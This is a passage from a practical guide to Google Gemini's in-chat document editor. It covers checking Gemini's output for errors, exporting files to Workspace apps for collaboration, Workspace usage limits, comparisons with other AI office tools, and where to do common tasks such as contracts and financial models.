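2. **Compare each chart with its figures.** On slide 3, the original costs should add up to £18,000, and the staff bar should be a little over three times as tall as the heating bar. If it looks ten times as tall, the axis probably doesn't start at zero. The title also has to match the chart. Staff account for 67% of the original cost, so "two-thirds" is right.

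3. **Trace every claim to a source.** Gemini might write that Saturday opening "will increase visits by 30%", which nothing in the prompt supports. Smaller changes are harder to spot. "Over half of residents want Saturday opening" sounds like the survey result, but the library surveyed its members, who probably use it more than other residents do.

4. **Look for changes to the other slides.** Save a copy before each important request and go through the two versions side by side, including the slides that Gemini had no reason to touch. The desktop version of PowerPoint also has a Compare command on its Review tab. Check the speaker notes, which a PDF copy may leave out, and the slide numbers. Talk to Your Slides sometimes replaced automatic slide numbers with typed ones, which look the same until somebody moves a slide.

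## Finishing the file elsewhere and choosing another tool

The in-chat editor suits a file that one person writes and finishes. When a second person needs to comment on or edit the file, it's time to move it to Google Docs, Sheets or Slides, or to Microsoft Office.

### What the in-chat editor seems to lack

The passages Rijo quotes from the announcement don't mention comments, version history, file sharing or editing by several people at once. Google's weekly summary, reprinted in Releasebot's *Google Workspace Updates & Release Notes* (2026), doesn't mention them either.

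This doesn't prove that the editor lacks them, but it would be odd for Google to add shared editing and not advertise it. For the older Canvas workspace, Google's *Generate presentations in the Gemini app* (2025) told users to export their slides to Google Slides to "collaborate with others". The safest assumption is that users of this editor also need to export a file to collaborate on it.

The Gemini app lets people share a chat, but this is a poor substitute for sharing the file. The other person may see every prompt and abandoned draft, and Google doesn't say whether they could edit the file.

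Suppose the teacher with the school trip letter wants two colleagues to read it. If the teacher downloads the letter and emails it to them, each may send back different corrections, which the teacher then has to combine. In Google Docs, both colleagues can comment on the same copy, and the teacher can restore an earlier version if one of them deletes something by mistake.

The best time to export is after the last big rewrite and before anyone else sees the file. If you export earlier, colleagues may comment on paragraphs that Gemini is about to replace.

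### Keeping one main copy

Google doesn't say whether later changes in Docs, Sheets or Slides appear in the chat. The word "export" suggests that they don't, and that the user ends up with two separate files.

Editing both copies can leave them with different information. If the teacher corrects the departure time in Docs and then goes back to the chat to ask for a packing list, the chat's new version may still have the old time.

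The user can test in a minute whether an edit made in Docs appears in the chat, by exporting a short document, changing one word in Docs, then reopening the chat and looking at the preview. The other direction is worth testing too, by changing a word in the chat and looking in Docs.

Unless the test shows that the copies are linked, all changes after the export should go into the exported file. There is little reason to go back to the chat, because many plans also include Gemini in Docs, Sheets and Slides.

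### How the side panel differs

Gemini's side panel in Docs, Sheets and Slides can work on the file that is already open.

In Docs, users can ask for changes to the whole document or to selected text, much as in the chat, according to Google. The main difference is that Gemini shows its edits as suggestions, and the user clicks "Accept all" or "Reject all". Kim, the Google vice president, said the edits "remain private until you approve them", according to ITPro's *Google Workspace just got a huge Gemini update*. Colleagues with the same document open therefore won't see edits the user is still considering.

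This makes Docs a better place for risky edits, because a user can read the suggested wording while the original is still in the document. Google doesn't describe an approval step like this for the in-chat editor, where the user needs a saved copy to compare the two versions.

In Slides, the side panel can build a whole presentation from files in Drive and match the style of an existing deck. Google (2026) adds that Gemini will suggest relevant files, emails and chats for the user to include.

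The table compares the in-chat editor with the side panel, including the features that Google added in September 2026.

| | In-chat editor | Side panel |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A file that Gemini creates in the chat | An open file, or a request for a new one |
| Existing files | The user can attach them as sources, but Google doesn't say whether they open for editing | Gemini can edit the open file and draw on others in Drive |
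| Email | Possibly, if the user connects Google Workspace to the Gemini app | Yes, if the user or administrator allows it |
| Reviewing Gemini's changes | Google describes no approval step | In Docs, the user accepts or rejects suggestions |
| Plans | Free and paid | Mainly the middle and upper paid plans |
| Languages | All languages the Gemini app supports | English only at launch for the September features |
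| Limits | Those of the Gemini app | Separate limits for many features |

### What Google added in September 2026

Before September, people had to be in Docs to have Gemini create a personalised document, and in Sheets to have it build a spreadsheet. On 9 September, Google announced that people could ask for either kind of file from Gmail, Drive, Docs, Slides or Google Chat, its messaging application. One sample prompt for Gmail is "Create a tracker for this project in a new spreadsheet". Gemini makes the file in the background and saves it to Drive.

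The new features are most useful when the material is already in Google's applications. In *Less switching, more flow*, Daley (2026) gives the example of a manager who asks for a strategy brief at short notice. Gemini can take the goals and next steps from a long email thread, add details from related files and chats, and put a link to the finished document beside the inbox. In the Gemini app, the user might first have to find and attach the files.

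When Gemini draws on more sources, the user also has more to check. An email thread may contain three versions of a budget, and Gemini could use the second instead of the final one. Naming the final version in the prompt, or attaching only that file, makes this less likely.

Gemini can also expose private information by copying details from a user's emails into a presentation, where everyone who receives it can read them. Google promises that Gemini can't open a document that the user can't open, but this doesn't remove the risk, because the user can usually read emails that their colleagues can't. Anything Gemini assembled from an inbox is worth checking for salaries, complaints and private remarks before sharing.

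Gemini asks for confirmation before some actions. If a user in Docs asks it to email the sales team, it first shows a preview that the user can edit. According to Google, when someone asks for a presentation in Drive, Gemini may ask questions and then writes a plan for the user to approve. The user can change the order of the slides at that point.

The September features are available on Business Standard and Plus, Enterprise Standard and Plus, and the personal AI Pro and AI Ultra plans, although AI Pro doesn't include scheduling. Schools need the Google AI Pro for Education add-on. The free and AI Plus plans aren't listed, so their users may have to create the file in the Gemini app and finish it by hand.

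Google repeats its enterprise privacy promise in the same announcement, which also covers personal plans. People with personal accounts should check their own terms before relying on that promise.

### How many requests Workspace allows

A company can have Gemini in Sheets and still run out of requests. Google's *About AI usage limits* gives these monthly limits for each user:

| Feature | Business Starter | Business Standard and Plus, Enterprise Standard and Plus | With AI Expanded Access |
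|---|---|---|---|
| Build and edit spreadsheets | No access | 100 | 500 |
| Fill cells with the AI function in Sheets | No access | 5,000 cells | 25,000 cells |
| Match a writing style or document format in Docs | No access | 30 | 150 |
| Generate images with Nano Banana Pro in Slides and Vids | 5 | 30 | 300 |

AI Expanded Access is an add-on that an organisation can buy for specific people, such as its finance team. Nano Banana Pro is one of Google's image models, and Vids is Google's video app. In education, only the AI Pro for Education add-on includes building and editing spreadsheets, with a limit of 500 requests a month.

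One hundred requests a month is about five per working day. That is plenty for someone who makes an occasional budget, but not for someone who builds spreadsheets all day. A follow-up such as "try again" counts as another request, so a vague prompt that needs four corrections uses five requests. Simple questions, such as how a formula works or where to find a value, don't count.

The AI function's limit is instead measured in the number of cells it fills. Someone who uses it to sort 2,000 customer comments into categories uses 2,000 of the 5,000 cells. If the categories are wrong, a second attempt brings the total to 4,000, which leaves too few for a third. Trying the instruction on 20 comments first would use only 20 cells.

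Unused requests don't carry over to the next month, and colleagues can't share them. Monthly limits reset at midnight Pacific Time on the first of the month, which is 8 a.m. in London.

Presentations are harder to plan for because Google lists "promotional access", a temporary period of more generous use, for generating them in Slides until 1 December 2026 and gives no figure for usage after that. Editable slides are usually the better choice, and creating one doesn't use up the image allowance, but "Beautify as image" and "Create slide image" do.

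For Business Standard through Enterprise Plus, the Gemini app's limits now include up to 25 prompts to the Pro model every four hours. Google lists the app's limits separately from the Sheets allowance, so editing a spreadsheet in the chat probably doesn't use that allowance, though Google doesn't say so directly. If that's right, someone on Business Starter can still have Gemini build a spreadsheet in the chat, then export it and finish it by hand in Sheets.

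### ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Other companies offered similar tools before Google released its editor. Unless another date is given, the details here are current to the end of 2025. Features and plans change quickly, so it's best to check a company's current help pages before paying.

OpenAI added a workspace called canvas to ChatGPT in October 2024. It opened documents and code beside the conversation, and users could type changes, highlight a passage for ChatGPT to revise, or restore an earlier version. OpenAI first offered it to paying customers and extended it to free accounts that December. ChatGPT could also produce downloadable office files, such as spreadsheets. By 2026 OpenAI had a separate product for spreadsheets, ChatGPT for Excel.

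Anthropic gave Claude the ability to create and edit Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files in September 2025, starting with paid plans. Users could upload an existing file, describe the change and download the result, then make manual edits in the usual program. The following month, Anthropic began testing Claude for Excel with some paying customers. This tool works in a panel beside an open workbook.

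Microsoft 365 Copilot is closer to Google's side panel than to its in-chat editor. It works inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint, so the user has all the normal editing tools and can start from an existing file. Businesses bought it as an add-on to a Microsoft 365 plan. Microsoft began including a more limited Copilot in its Personal and Family subscriptions in January 2025.

None of this shows which product edits most accurately, and in MBABench even two products from the same company produced workbooks of different quality. Compatibility with the program a person's colleagues use is often a better reason to choose a product, because a team that keeps everything in Word gains little from an editor whose files it must convert each time.

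Someone who does have a choice can run a small test by giving each product the same file and the same request, then counting the missed changes and the unwanted ones. A file from real work is best if it contains nothing confidential. A single attempt is weak evidence because the same product may do better or worse the next time, so it helps to repeat the test with three or four different files.

### Where to do four common jobs

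A one-page handout can stay in the chat until it's finished. Suppose a gardening club wants a page on making compost. A member using a computer can ask for a Google Doc, type in small corrections, and have Gemini shorten any section that is too long. The member then downloads it as a PDF and prints a test copy before printing fifty. Keeping the Doc as well will make next year's changes easier. If the committee has to approve the text, the member should export it before asking for comments.

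A shared contract belongs in Docs or Word from the start because both sides need to see who changed what. Asking the Gemini app for a corrected contract could produce a second document with changes nobody agreed to. If a designer and a client are negotiating the payment date, the designer can ask Gemini in Docs to explain the clause or suggest clearer wording, as long as both agree to let Gemini process the contract.

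The designer shouldn't simply accept Gemini's wording, though, because the client might not notice the change. It is better to type the new clause in Docs' Suggesting mode, which marks each change for the client to approve. Before signing, the designer should compare the final contract with the last version both sides approved. According to Releasebot, the Compare documents tool in Docs has also accepted Word files since November 2026, which helps if the client sends back a Word copy. A lawyer should still read any contract where a mistake would be expensive.

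A financial model with several worksheets is best built in Sheets or Excel, whichever its readers use. For example, a café owner planning a second branch might need separate worksheets for sales, staff, rent, the loan and cash. The owner should decide what each worksheet calculates, then have Gemini build them one at a time, checking each before starting the next. With one request to build each worksheet and four to revise it, all five would take 25 requests, a quarter of the standard monthly allowance.

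Google has recently added two features to Sheets that affect how the owner checks the spreadsheet. When Gemini fills cells with information from the web, it now lists the sources in each cell, so the owner can look up where an estimate of local rents came from. Sheets also has a manual calculation setting, which stops formulas from updating until the user asks. When it's on, changing the rent won't change the total, and a working formula will look like a hard-coded value, so it's worth recalculating the sheet before deciding that Gemini made a mistake.

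On a phone, the Gemini app is adequate for correcting a PDF. If the file is a Google Doc or Sheet in Drive, the user can open it in the Docs or Sheets app and type the correction. Gemini in Sheets also reached Android and then iPhones in the autumn, although Google presents it there mainly as a way to analyse data.

A Doc that exists only in the chat is more awkward to edit. The user could ask Gemini for a PDF version and edit that, but would then have to check the whole new file on a small screen. Unless the correction is urgent, it's better to wait for a computer. Anyone who expects to make changes while travelling should export the file to Drive before leaving. If they correct a PDF made from a Doc, they also need to correct the Doc later, or the mistake will return in the next PDF made from it.
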